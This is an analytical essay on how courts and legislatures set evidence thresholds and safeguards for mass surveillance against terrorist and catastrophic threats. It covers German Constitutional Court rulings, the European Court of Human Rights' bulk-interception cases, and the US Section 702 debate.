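Germany's Federal Constitutional Court demands more evidence than the EU's judges do before the state may search the records of people it does not suspect. In a case about the hunt for terrorists after September 2001, the court held that a larger threat can lower the amount of evidence a government needs, but only down to a minimum. For a serious intrusion, that minimum applies however many lives are threatened.

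### The search for sleepers

Some of the September 2001 attackers had lived in Germany, and police feared that the country still harboured "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they attack. To find them, police forces across Germany used electronic profiling (*Rasterfahndung*), in which police obtain records from other bodies and a computer picks out the people who match a profile. The technique dates from the fight against terrorism in the 1970s. This time police searched for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from one of a list of mainly Muslim countries.

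The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* describes the search in North Rhine-Westphalia. On 2 October 2001, a local court in Düsseldorf ordered the state's universities and residents' registration offices, and the national register of foreigners, to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. Police received about 5.2 million records. The computer found 11,004 matches, and the police deleted the rest by 10 December.

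Nationwide, the state forces sent at least 31,988 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other lists of people, such as holders of pilot's licences and those who needed security clearance for nuclear work. More than four years later, the search had not identified any sleepers or led to charges against anyone it had profiled.

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the Düsseldorf order and lost in two higher courts before the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour. The judges found, by six votes to two, that the lower courts had violated his right to informational self-determination, the right to decide how much of one's personal life to disclose. In *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional*, Kett-Straub called the ruling shocking news for police and intelligence agencies.

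The court upheld the state's police law because it allowed profiling only against a "present danger", meaning damage that has already begun or will almost certainly occur very soon. The lower courts had stretched that phrase to cover the general possibility of a terrorist attack because an attack would do so much damage.

### Why the judges considered the intrusion serious

The search easily passed the early steps of the proportionality test. Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim, profiling can help even if it affects a great many people and produces few useful leads, and the judges saw no milder method that would work as well. The outcome therefore depended on the final balancing step, and in particular on how severe the intrusion was.

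Most of the individual facts, such as a date of birth or a field of study, were fairly harmless. The judges worried more about what police could learn by combining them. The law let police demand almost any data from any public or private body, apart from professional and official secrets, so it came close to allowing the complete personality profiles that the German constitution forbids. The data also included religion. A match made a man more likely to face further investigation, and a search aimed at Muslim foreigners risked stigmatising them as a group.

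The fact that the men had given police no reason to look at them mattered most to the outcome. Detectives usually look for unusual behaviour, but sleepers try to behave like everyone else, so conformity became part of the profile in this search. A law-abiding student could have done nothing to avoid a match. The judges found that the search clearly interfered with the rights of the roughly 11,000 men whose records matched. But they took all 5.2 million into account when weighing the search, because groundless searches on that scale can make people feel watched and deter them from using their rights.

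### The minimum of a specific danger

The majority accepted that the state may act on a lower probability of damage when the threatened damage is greater and the intrusion is lighter. The required probability must also reflect how likely the intrusion is to succeed, but the state can never act without a sufficient probability of damage.

The Federal Constitutional Court required at least a specific danger for profiling, meaning a sufficient probability, based on the facts of the individual case, that damage will occur in the foreseeable future. The general threat of terrorism since September 2001 did not meet this standard, but facts showing that someone was preparing an attack would have. Alexy similarly holds that graver intrusions need more certain premises, but his formula gives some weight even to very weak premises, which the Court excludes.

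The standard is less strict in some ways than it sounds. The judges did not require a present danger, because profiling takes so long that it would usually come too late to avert one. They also accepted a "permanent danger", where damage is sufficiently likely over a long period and could occur at any moment. Sleepers might pose such a danger, if there were specific facts to show it. The police also do not need a suspect beforehand, since profiling is meant to find one.

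Some arithmetic shows how much the minimum matters for very large harms. On the expected-harm view, surveillance is permissible if

p × s × D ≥ I

where p is the probability of the attack, D the harm it would do, s the share of the risk that the surveillance removes, and I the harm of the intrusion. The lowest acceptable probability is therefore I ÷ (s × D). Suppose a profiling programme does as much harm as 100 deaths and would halve the risk. The Court gave no figure for its minimum, so take 1 in 20 purely as an illustration.

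| Deaths threatened | Probability needed without a minimum | Probability needed with a minimum of 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 20 |

The minimum does not change the required probability for an attack that would kill a thousand people, but raises it 250,000-fold for one that would kill a billion.

The majority required a minimum of specific evidence so that the state's duty to protect people would not override their rights against the state. If a grave enough threat always outweighed those rights, proportionality would protect people only from measures that were useless or unnecessary. The requirement also has a practical benefit, because a judge can test facts about an actual attack in preparation. Without it, a large enough harm could justify almost any programme, even when multiplied by a tiny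 probability that nobody can check.

### Justice Haas's dissent

Justice Haas, who wrote the only dissenting opinion, defended what German lawyers call reverse proportionality, the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before police may act. In her view, the lower courts had been right to count the scale of a possible attack in the state's favour. She argued that profiling would be useless if police had to wait until a danger was present. The majority had partly addressed this objection by requiring only a specific danger, not a present one.

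She disagreed mainly about the intrusion, which she considered minor. The men had already given the data to public bodies, and anybody could learn where a man lived or what he studied by asking around. She did not think a search becomes worse for one man because it also covers five million others. If anything, she thought, the large number protects him, since nobody notices him as an individual until the list has shrunk to fewer than a hundred names. She also doubted that people would change their behaviour because a computer had compared their records for a few seconds.

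She was right that each person's burden does not grow with the number of people searched, though the total burden does. Other parts of her argument fit the case less well. She expected profiling to stigmatise nobody because it would stay out of public view, but this order was public, which is how the student could challenge it. The matches also went into a national database of possible sleepers, which few people would consider anonymous.

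Haas also rejected the idea that security comes at the expense of freedom. The dissent argued that people who fear for their lives cannot plan or develop freely, so a state that protects them makes them freer, including those whose records it searches. This argument is clearly strong when the threat is to civilisation, because the dead have no freedom and the survivors of a collapse might have little. But it supports every security measure that works, so it does not help decide how much surveillance is too much. The majority thought that a state could hardly achieve absolute security without abolishing freedom.

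Haas and the majority disagreed less than the result suggests. The majority's principle allows weaker evidence for lighter intrusions, so if Haas was right about how light this one was, that principle might have supported a lower threshold. The Court developed the principle in later cases.

### How the later judgments moved the threshold

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) concerned the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office against international terrorism, which included bugging homes, tapping phones and secretly searching computers. The judges allowed the legislature to permit such covert surveillance when there is a "sufficiently identifiable danger", a lower standard than a specific danger, even if nobody can yet foresee the exact course of events. The facts must show what kind of incident might occur, that it would happen within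 a foreseeable time, and who is probably involved.

The judges relaxed the standard further for terrorism, because terrorists often plan far ahead and may have no criminal record. Police can watch a person without knowing what type of attack he might commit or when, if his own conduct makes it specifically probable that he will commit one before long. The judges gave the example of someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp abroad.

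The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) dealt with software that links separate police databases. Police in the state of Hesse used a Palantir system in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of them, they used it as a precaution to prevent crimes rather than to avert an existing danger. The court found the rules for these precautionary uses unconstitutional, along with a similar law in Hamburg that police had not yet used.

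If an analysis intrudes seriously on people's rights, police need at least an identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as life. If the legislature limits the data and methods so narrowly that the intrusion becomes much lighter, protecting such an interest can be enough, even without an identifiable danger. The judges regarded software that rates how dangerous a person is as particularly intrusive, and allowed self-learning systems in police work only with special safeguards. Software that identifies dangerous places without producing information about individuals may only have to comply with the ordinary limits on the purposes for which police use data.

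A government without evidence of a particular danger can therefore design a milder measure. This is close to Haas's position, except that the law itself must make the intrusion light.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal Criminal Police Office Act II* (2024) applied the demand for facts to stored data. Police could keep basic details of people charged with crimes, such as name, address and alleged offence, in a shared network in case they became useful. The judges held that a charge alone does not justify this. Facts must make it sufficiently likely that the person will have some connection with future crimes and that the stored data would help to prevent or prosecute them. The law must also limit how long the data is kept, because such predictions weaken over time. The judges let the old rules continue until 31 July 2025 at the latest.

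If police need a forecast about that particular person to keep the name of someone charged with a crime, they could hardly keep a file on everybody because someone might make a virus. But the Court has not banned all precautionary storage. In 2016 it confirmed that police may in principle use phone data retained as a precaution, if the crime or danger is serious enough.

| Ruling | Measure | Minimum evidence | Must police have a person in mind? |
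|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Searching the records of millions of people for a profile | A specific danger | No |
| 2016 | Covert surveillance that reaches deep into private life | An identifiable danger, or conduct that makes a terrorist act specifically probable | Yes |
| 2023 | Seriously intrusive automated analysis of police data | An identifiable danger | Yes |
| 2024 | Precautionary storage of data about people charged with crimes | Facts that make a link to future crimes sufficiently likely | Yes |

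The Federal Constitutional Court also held in 2024 that a judge's approval cannot make up for a threshold that is too low. A government therefore cannot avoid the evidence requirement by adding procedural safeguards.

### A civilisational threat with no known suspect

Suppose an intelligence service learns that somebody has stolen samples of a deadly virus and bought the equipment to make it more contagious, but does not know who. This is a specific danger, so under the 2006 rule police could search the records of millions of people for those with the right training and access to the laboratory, even without a suspect.

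Suppose instead that a journal publishes a method that would let anybody with modest skill make such a virus, and there is no sign that anyone is trying. The government might call this a permanent danger, because thousands of people could use the method and a few of them probably would. The publication is a fact, but after September 2001 there was also solid evidence that capable and willing terrorists existed, and the Court still required facts pointing to an attack. A German court would probably find the publication insufficient too, at least until somebody tried to use the method. In Bostrom's scenario, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the loss of the first city would surely provide enough evidence, but the first attack with an engineered virus might be the only one.

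No facts of this kind would exist for a technology that nobody has invented, so the rule would forbid any serious intrusion.

The published method is the hardest case for the German rule, because an attack could follow very soon after the first sign of it. The Düsseldorf court issued its order three weeks after the September attacks, and police had finished sorting the records at most ten weeks later. A search like that might catch a group that needed a year to prepare, but it would be useless against somebody who could finish the work in a week.

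*An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances* defends a view on which waiting for specific facts could be a terrible mistake when many lives are at stake. Supporters of the minimum can reply that a government can always describe some catastrophe that would justify the power it wants. This is a good reason for caution about powers that officials will hold for decades, but it is less convincing if independent scientists agree that an attack is fairly likely, even though nobody can point to a plot. The judges ruled in 2016 that assumptions based on general experience are not enough on their own, and much scientific forecasting would fall into that category.

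Under the 2023 judgment, a German legislature could authorise narrow, lightly intrusive analysis to protect life without waiting for an identifiable danger. But a single life already counts as an especially important interest, so a threat to a billion people would not fall into a higher class.

### Limits that no threat can remove

German law forbids some measures even when the danger is certain, and the clearest example concerns killing. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's headquarters in Frankfurt. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after officials met his demands. Partly in response, parliament passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon.

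The same eight judges who decided the profiling case struck this power down seven weeks earlier, in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). They reasoned that a state that shoots down innocent passengers as a means of saving others treats them as objects and so violates human dignity, which the constitution protects without exception. For Lepsius, the case raised the ultimate question in balancing security and freedom, which is whether security concerns may override individual lives.

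The judges rejected the argument by the law's defenders that the passengers would die anyway. They said that a person's dignity does not depend on how long he has left to live, and that a minister on the ground could seldom be sure the passengers were doomed. They called the idea that passengers consent by boarding the plane a preposterous fiction. They had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because the attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back. But the shoot-down provision was void even for that case, because the federal parliament had no authority to enact it.

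Surveillance has its own absolute limits, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2016. One protects the "core of private life", which covers people's feelings, reflections and most personal experiences, and especially private conversations with a spouse, a close friend or a doctor. The state may not target this core or use what it learns from it, however important the security interest. Planning a crime is outside the core, so a man's conversation with his wife about a bomb attack is not protected, but a confession to a priest is. Police cannot always avoid intruding on the core by accident, but when they do intrude, they must stop recording and delete what they have.

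Human dignity also rules out surveillance so prolonged and complete that the state records almost all of a person's movements and expressions of private life and could build a personality profile. The "freedom tag" that Bostrom imagined would do this to everybody. If its software discarded intimate conversations at once, that could reduce the conflict with the core of private life, but the surveillance would be just as total.

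An absolute limit is easier to defend for killing than for surveillance. Someone who thinks the state must never shoot down a plane carrying innocent passengers could still accept that it may listen to a couple's private conversation if that would save a billion people. The judges hold that people need a domain beyond the state's reach to develop freely. That is a reason to give this domain great weight, but it doesn't show that the domain should outweigh everything else.

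The aircraft judgment also contains a reservation directly relevant to civilisational threats. Some lawyers argue that citizens must sacrifice even their lives if this is the only way to protect the community from attacks aimed at its destruction. The Federal Constitutional Court left open whether such a duty exists, because the 2005 law dealt with grave accidents and ordinary crimes. An engineered pandemic intended to end civilisation would be a much clearer example of such an attack than a hijacked plane. If people could owe the state their lives in that situation, they could presumably owe it their privacy too. But this is an inference from a question the Court declined to answer, and the Court attached no such reservation when it described the core of private life as absolute in 2016.

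### People who have done nothing to incur surveillance

Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen reach a similarly demanding standard from moral philosophy. They borrow the idea of liability from Jeff McMahan's work on war. A person is liable to some harm if his involvement in a threat means that harming him to stop it would not wrong him. Philosophers such as Macnish have mostly discussed surveillance of liable people, but almost nobody under bulk surveillance is involved in a threat. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that even suspicious behaviour does not make someone liable. They imagine a researcher who often visits extremist websites because she wants to prevent terrorism. Watching her might be understandable, but it would still wrong her.

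They also think it matters whether the state intends the intrusion. In one of their examples, an agency monitors a known plotter with crude tools that unavoidably collect the details of 10,000 other people. In another, it deliberately collects the details of 10,000 people to learn what leads to radicalisation. The intrusion is equal, but they argue that the deliberate programme needs larger benefits to justify it. They compare this with bombing in war, where many people accept bombing a munitions factory even though it will kill some civilians, but reject killing civilians to terrorise the enemy.

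Their standard, "wide proportionality+", can be written as:

B ≥ c × N × C

B is the benefit of the surveillance, and C is the moral cost the intrusion would have if it were only a side effect. N is the factor by which intending the intrusion makes it worse, and c is the ratio of benefit to cost that proportionality ordinarily requires. They give no value for N but think it is very large. They conclude that mass surveillance programmes such as the American PRISM and the British TEMPORA appear to fail this test, although an extreme emergency might justify something similar.

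A large N makes bulk surveillance hard to justify, but a big enough expected harm can outweigh any fixed N, whereas German judges applying their minimum would still ask for specific facts. Take the earlier threat with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a billion people, and a programme that would halve that chance, saving 500 expected lives. Let c be 1 and C be equivalent to 5 deaths. If N is 10, the programme's weighted harm is equivalent to 50 deaths and it passes, but if N is 1,000, the weighted harm rises to 5,000 and it fails. If the chance of the attack is instead one in a thousand, the programme saves 500,000 expected lives and passes even with the larger N.

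N is probably not so large for minor burdens. Airport staff deliberately search passengers they do not suspect, and few people think this needs hundreds of times the usual benefit. Justice Jackson's roadblock for a kidnapped child is a similar case. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen accept that the harms of war are far worse than those of surveillance, but see no reason why intention should matter less in one than in the other. The airport example suggests that intention does matter less when the harm is small. However, unlike secret bulk collection, an airport search is brief and open, and passengers know about it before they decide to fly.

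The police in North Rhine-Westphalia needed the whole set of records to sort it, so collecting innocent people's data was part of their method, much as it was in the radicalisation study. This counts against the objection that bulk collection does not intend to intrude on innocent people at all, even though the police would gladly have received only the sleepers' records and they deleted the millions that did not match.

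A better reply is that a pandemic threatens the people under surveillance along with everyone else. In the standard war cases, an innocent bystander suffers for somebody else's benefit, whereas here each person might reasonably accept a small intrusion to reduce his own danger. This reply would not have satisfied the 11,004 men in North Rhine-Westphalia whose names went on to the federal police, because they faced no greater risk from terrorism than their neighbours, whose names did not.

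## The view that safeguards matter more than the size of the threat

German judges ask what facts a government has about a coming attack. Those facts are often secret, and an international court may never see them. The European Court of Human Rights has mostly examined safeguards instead. It accepts that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but asks who approves the interception, who checks it afterwards and what officials may do with the results.

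The best argument for this approach is that judges can check safeguards more easily than they can estimate a threat. Suppose a government wants to intercept communications because somebody might release a virus that would kill a billion people. The expected harm is 100 times greater if the yearly chance is one in a million than if it is one in a hundred million. A judge who tried to weigh privacy against safety would have to take the probability from the intelligence service that wants the power. But the judge can find out quite easily whether an independent person approved a search, whether the analyst wrote down a reason and whether the service deleted the data on time.

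Whether or not the threat turns out to be real, safeguards also address people's reasonable fear that officials will misuse surveillance. Someone can hold this view and still think the size of a threat matters morally, because the claim is only that courts are bad at measuring it. Germany's Constitutional Court disagrees with this view and does not accept procedure as a substitute for evidence.

### Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

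In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that Britain was copying large amounts of traffic from undersea cables. Journalists and campaign groups, including Big Brother Watch, went to the European Court of Human Rights to challenge the British government's powers to intercept communications in bulk, receive material that foreign agencies had intercepted, and obtain communications data from phone and internet companies. The court's highest formation, the Grand Chamber, gave judgment on 25 May 2021.

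The judges divided bulk interception into four stages and held that the right to privacy applies at all of them, but that the intrusion grows from one to the next. They considered an analyst reading one person's messages a particularly serious intrusion, but not the initial copying of messages, most of which are immediately discarded. This is a middle position in the dispute over whether collecting data that no one reads intrudes on privacy, and it led the court to require what it called end-to-end safeguards.

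| Stage | Main safeguards the court required | What it found missing in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The service intercepts and briefly keeps communications | A body independent of the government approves the purpose and scope in advance | A minister approved the warrants |
| Software applies selectors | The application names the categories of selector; officials justify, record and get internal approval for any selector tied to an identifiable person | Both the categories and the internal approval |
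| Analysts examine the matches | Clear rules on selection and use, detailed records, independent supervision | Adequate protection for journalists' confidential material |
| The service keeps, uses or shares the results | Limits on storage and sharing, deletion, independent review afterwards | No serious defect |

Britain therefore lost on bulk interception and on obtaining data from companies, but won on receiving foreign intelligence. On the same day, the court found fault with Sweden's system in *Centrum för rättvisa*, partly because it had no effective review after the event.

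The court does not say in either judgment that bulk interception is wrong in principle. *National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026) lists the eight questions the court now asks about a bulk interception law. They cover the grounds for interception, whose communications the state may intercept, how it authorises interception, how analysts select and use material, when they may share it, how long interception and storage may last, who supervises the system, and who reviews compliance afterwards. A government could answer all eight without showing that its system had ever stopped an attack.

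### Podchasov and encryption

*Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024, concerned a law that made messaging services store everyone's messages and help the security service decrypt them. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help it read the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused. Only the people in an end-to-end encrypted chat hold its keys, and the company said it could not open the six users' chats without weakening the protection for all its users.

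The court accepted this argument and found the duty to decrypt disproportionate. An order against six named suspects can become a measure against everyone who uses a system if the only way to carry it out is to weaken that system, and this problem is not limited to Russia.

The judges also held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of messages, without sufficient safeguards, impairs "the very essence" of the right to private life. When a law does this, the number of lives at stake makes no difference, as with the essence test in EU law. But because the ruling refers to insufficient safeguards, a state with better procedures might, as Duroy and Scheinin point out, persuade the court that even this kind of access is acceptable.

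### Britain's double lock

Britain had already replaced the law in question by the time it lost in Strasbourg. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant for bulk interception, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. People call this the double lock. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) explains that this office also approves warrants for targeted interception, for hacking devices and for holding large personal datasets. A separate office handles requests for communications data.

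Commissioners see the secret case for a warrant, which Strasbourg judges do not, and review the minister's finding that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. They apply the principles of judicial review, so they mostly ask whether the minister's conclusion was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding the matter afresh. This is a check on badly argued applications, but a weaker one on estimates of danger that reasonable people could dispute.

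Parliament amended the Act in 2024 and created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category of such data, the agencies can authorise individual datasets within it themselves. The double lock on bulk interception appears to be unchanged as of late 2026.

### Section 702

The American system relies on similar safeguards, and its record is unusually well documented. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. Every year a special court approved the categories of intelligence the government could seek and its rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the agencies used it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year.

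Whether the Section 702 program counts as bulk surveillance depends on the definition. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, notes that the board has twice said it does not, because analysts choose each target individually. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that targets need not be suspected of anything harmful, and that the agencies inevitably collect messages from Americans who write to targets. Most people in the database may well have given no grounds for suspicion, which makes the rules for searching it especially important.

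Officials may search the data for an American's name or email address only if they have a specific reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. For years the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) often ignored this rule. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the bureau has admitted improper searches for people involved in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and for people arrested in the protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. The board had concluded in 2014 that the programme would be a poor tool for monitoring political activists, because agencies cannot target Americans. The later searches show that a database can be useful for monitoring activists even if nobody collected it for that purpose.

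Much of the misuse came from a default setting. FBI staff used one system to search many databases, and it included Section 702 data unless they opted out. In the summer of 2021 the bureau made them opt in, and searches about Americans fell from 3.2 million in the first half of the year to 223,000 in the second. Almost all of the 3.2 million were one user's searches about possible victims of a Russian cyber threat, so the new default explains only part of the drop. But searches kept falling, to 57,094 in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025.

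Congress tightened the rules in 2024. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search about an American in advance, and two audits follow. According to PCLOB, 98.66 per cent of these searches complied with the rules in the following year. At the 2025 volume, that would leave about 100 improper searches a year. The audits cover only the searches that the FBI identifies as about Americans, so the true number could be higher. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* reports that Congress made 56 changes, and that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

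This is fairly good evidence that safeguards can change what officials do. But Justice Department officials told the board's staff that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might also be deterring agents from searches they ought to run. Nobody has studied this systematically, and most of the evidence is anecdotal. If the officials are right, though, rules that keep agents from looking up protesters could also keep them from finding somebody with a virus.

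### How the law lapsed

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, which is also a safeguard because the government has to argue for the power again. President George W. Bush ordered secret surveillance after September 2001 without approval from Congress. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and replaced it with Section 702 in 2008. Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years.

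In April 2026 Congress could not agree on another renewal, and it extended the law for 10 days and then for 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). The main dispute was whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' communications. Talks then collapsed after President Donald Trump chose a housing official to lead the intelligence agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). The law expired on 12 June, for the first time since 2008.

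The surveillance continued because existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

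*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the final date as 17 March 2027. In November some senior members of Congress wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects the next Congress to pass a very different version.

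Democratic support fell because of doubts about who would run the system, not because the threat had become smaller. That fits the view that safeguards matter most, but it also means a country could lose a valuable power at a dangerous moment because people no longer trust the officials who hold it.

### An oversight board with one member

Congress can argue about Section 702 in public partly because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files and publish what it finds. The board should have five members and needs three to conduct official business. In 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The 2026 staff report was published while she was the only member, without a vote by a full board. It describes Section 702 as one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and raises the concern that the FBI may be searching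 too little. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, dismissed it as the work of a single member sympathetic to the agencies.

Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal judge found that an unlimited power to dismiss members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while the government appealed. The dispute was still continuing in November 2026, when James urged judges to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

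The staff report's figures may be accurate, and some come from an inspector general and the surveillance court. The written rules for Section 702 were also stricter in 2025 than ever before. But a safeguard that depends on an independent watchdog lasts only as long as the watchdog can function, and one president was able to deprive this one of its quorum within weeks of taking office.

### How officials judge intrusion

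Most decisions about intrusion never reach a court. Officials have to decide, often with little guidance, whether it is proportionate to run software on data the state already holds. To supplement the existing approval process, Janjeva and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, propose a list of questions under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources.

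Suppose an agency wants software to search its records for people who might be making a pathogen. Under these headings, an official would have to consider whether the software reads medical files or only company registers, how many innocent people it is likely to flag, and whether an analyst looks at each match before anyone acts on it. The official would also consider how the software works, who can see the results and how long the agency keeps them. These questions are useful because two programs that search for the same person can intrude on everyone else to very different degrees.

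The CETaS researchers also raise two problems that a case-by-case approach can easily miss. Several automated systems may feed into one another over the years and together intrude much more than any of them alone. A system may also intrude more at first, perhaps because developers need personal data to train it, but less later if it spares innocent people from human inspection. They say someone would have to find a way to measure that later reduction in intrusion. Until then, an agency could use the promise of more privacy later to justify almost any amount of data collection now.

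The framework has limits as a guide to catastrophic threats. It covers the analysis of data but not whether the state should have collected it. None of its six headings addresses the size of the threatened harm, so an official could complete the list and still not know how much intrusion a danger to a billion people would justify. The researchers interviewed only 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement.

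The SURVEILLE project, by contrast, gave officials separate numerical scores for intrusion and usefulness. This lets them see when a very useful method is also very intrusive, or when a mild one does not work. The submarine cable tap scored as only moderately useful, and Duroy and Scheinin add that the project found surveillance based on existing suspicion much more useful.

A score is easier to apply and to challenge than a list of questions, but it makes rough judgements look exact. The European Parliament praised the method in October 2015. Two weeks later, terrorists attacked Paris, and the European Commission soon proposed a new counter-terrorism law without any human rights assessment.

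### Has procedure replaced proportionality?

Duroy and Scheinin think the Strasbourg court has given up its main job. They argue that a proper test would require a basis in law, protect the essence of the right, and apply the usual steps of proportionality. The eight questions from *Big Brother Watch* really deal only with the legal basis. The court called British and Swedish interception valuable and left the rest to the two governments. The word "proportionality" appears 60 times in the British judgment, but in its own assessment the court uses it only to describe what national authorities should do.

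They also object that the court accepted the benefits without public evidence. The best-known evidence for Britain is six short, censored case descriptions in a 2015 official review. Duroy and Scheinin argue that in at least four of the cases, and possibly all six, investigators already had a suspect and used bulk data to learn more. Scheinin worked on SURVEILLE, so he is defending his own project's conclusion, but readers can check the descriptions, which are weak support for a power that affects millions of people.

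They also complain of double standards. In cases against Hungary and Bulgaria, the court demanded proof that safeguards worked in practice, and it was severe with Russia, but it largely took Britain and Sweden at their word. Interception equipment stays in place when governments change, which weakens the possible reply that Russian security services have earned more suspicion.

Defenders of the court reply with the principle of subsidiarity, under which national authorities are primarily responsible for protecting rights and an international court steps in when they fail. On this view, Strasbourg preserves proportionality by making sure that somebody with access to the secret files applies it, roughly as Britain's judicial commissioners do. The court's test is also more than a formality, since it found violations in both 2021 cases.

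This reply is convincing about who should weigh the evidence, but less so about what happens when nobody weighs it well. If a commissioner defers to a minister, and the Strasbourg court defers to the system that includes the commissioner, a bulk power can pass every check without anyone independent asking whether it is worth the intrusion. The court could avoid this without estimating threats itself by requiring governments to show, at least to a domestic judge who must give reasons, what benefit they expect and why a narrower measure would not provide it.

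Duroy and Scheinin propose a stricter alternative than a return to balancing. They argue that suspicionless mass surveillance violates the essence of privacy when it reaches intimate matters or conversations with family, doctors, lawyers or priests, and that nothing could then justify it, not even a threat to civilisation. They would allow surveillance of suspects if it passed the full proportionality test. They criticise the court for neglecting proportionality, but they would not apply it to much bulk surveillance either.

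### Safeguards against a much larger threat

Rules about access, records and deletion could work much as they do now even when the threat is catastrophic. Recording the reason for a search takes a few minutes whether the danger is a bomb or a pandemic. Safeguards would also matter more, because a power strong enough to stop a pandemic would do more damage if misused. However, the safeguards that depend on judging the danger would be harder to apply.

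A catastrophic threat most clearly weakens authorisation as a safeguard. A commissioner who believes that a billion lives are at risk will find almost any measure proportionate, and is no better able than other judges to check how likely the harm is. Time limits would also be much weaker. If anyone with modest skill could make a deadly virus, the danger would be the same every year, and so would the case for renewing the warrant.

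The laws also contain exceptions that nobody designed for a lasting threat of this kind. An FBI agent may search for an American without prior approval if the agent reasonably believes that the search could help reduce a threat to life. In urgent cases, British ministers may issue some targeted warrants before a commissioner has seen them, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide whether to approve them. These rules are sensible for a kidnapping, but officials could rely on them every day when the threat to life is permanent.

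The eight Strasbourg questions also set no upper limit on how much a state may watch. They concern intercepted communications, but a law that made everyone wear Bostrom's cameras could satisfy similar tests by providing for clear grounds, independent approval and prompt deletion. Only the idea that the right to privacy has an untouchable essence, which the court has so far used against Russia, would clearly rule out such a law.

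The American record suggests the greatest risk is that a frightened government will bypass the safeguards altogether. The Bush administration did so in 2001, after an attack that killed almost 3,000 people, and Congress took nearly six years to pass a law authorizing the surveillance. In June 2026, with no new attack, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Section 702. A government that had just lost a city would be under far more pressure than in either case. Safeguards built into the technology, such as encryption the state has no key to, would be harder to bypass quickly than a rule requiring officials to ask permission, but they would also be harder to lift in a real emergency.

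## The view that mass surveillance is itself a catastrophic risk

Supporters of broad surveillance usually assume that its benefits grow with the threat, while its expense and its harm to privacy and trust stay much the same. Critics of mass surveillance reply that the downsides grow too. If a frightened government might bypass its safeguards, the worst use it could make of a surveillance system counts against building one.

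A surveillance system that could stop every attacker would have to detect secret preparations, identify anyone helping, and locate the attackers before they acted. A government could use the same abilities against a dissident planning a march, or an official about to tell a newspaper that the government was breaking the law. A weaker system threatens such people less, but it also stops fewer attackers. When the threatened harm is catastrophic, a government may therefore face two small risks of catastrophe, one from an attack it fails to stop and the other from becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove.

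### Why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the second risk in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake the people they rule, and in the twentieth century they killed over 100 million civilians. That is roughly a twelfth of the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom sets as the threshold for civilisational devastation. The harm from a totalitarian regime is comparable to that from the worst attacks mainly if the regime lasts a very long time or covers much of the world.

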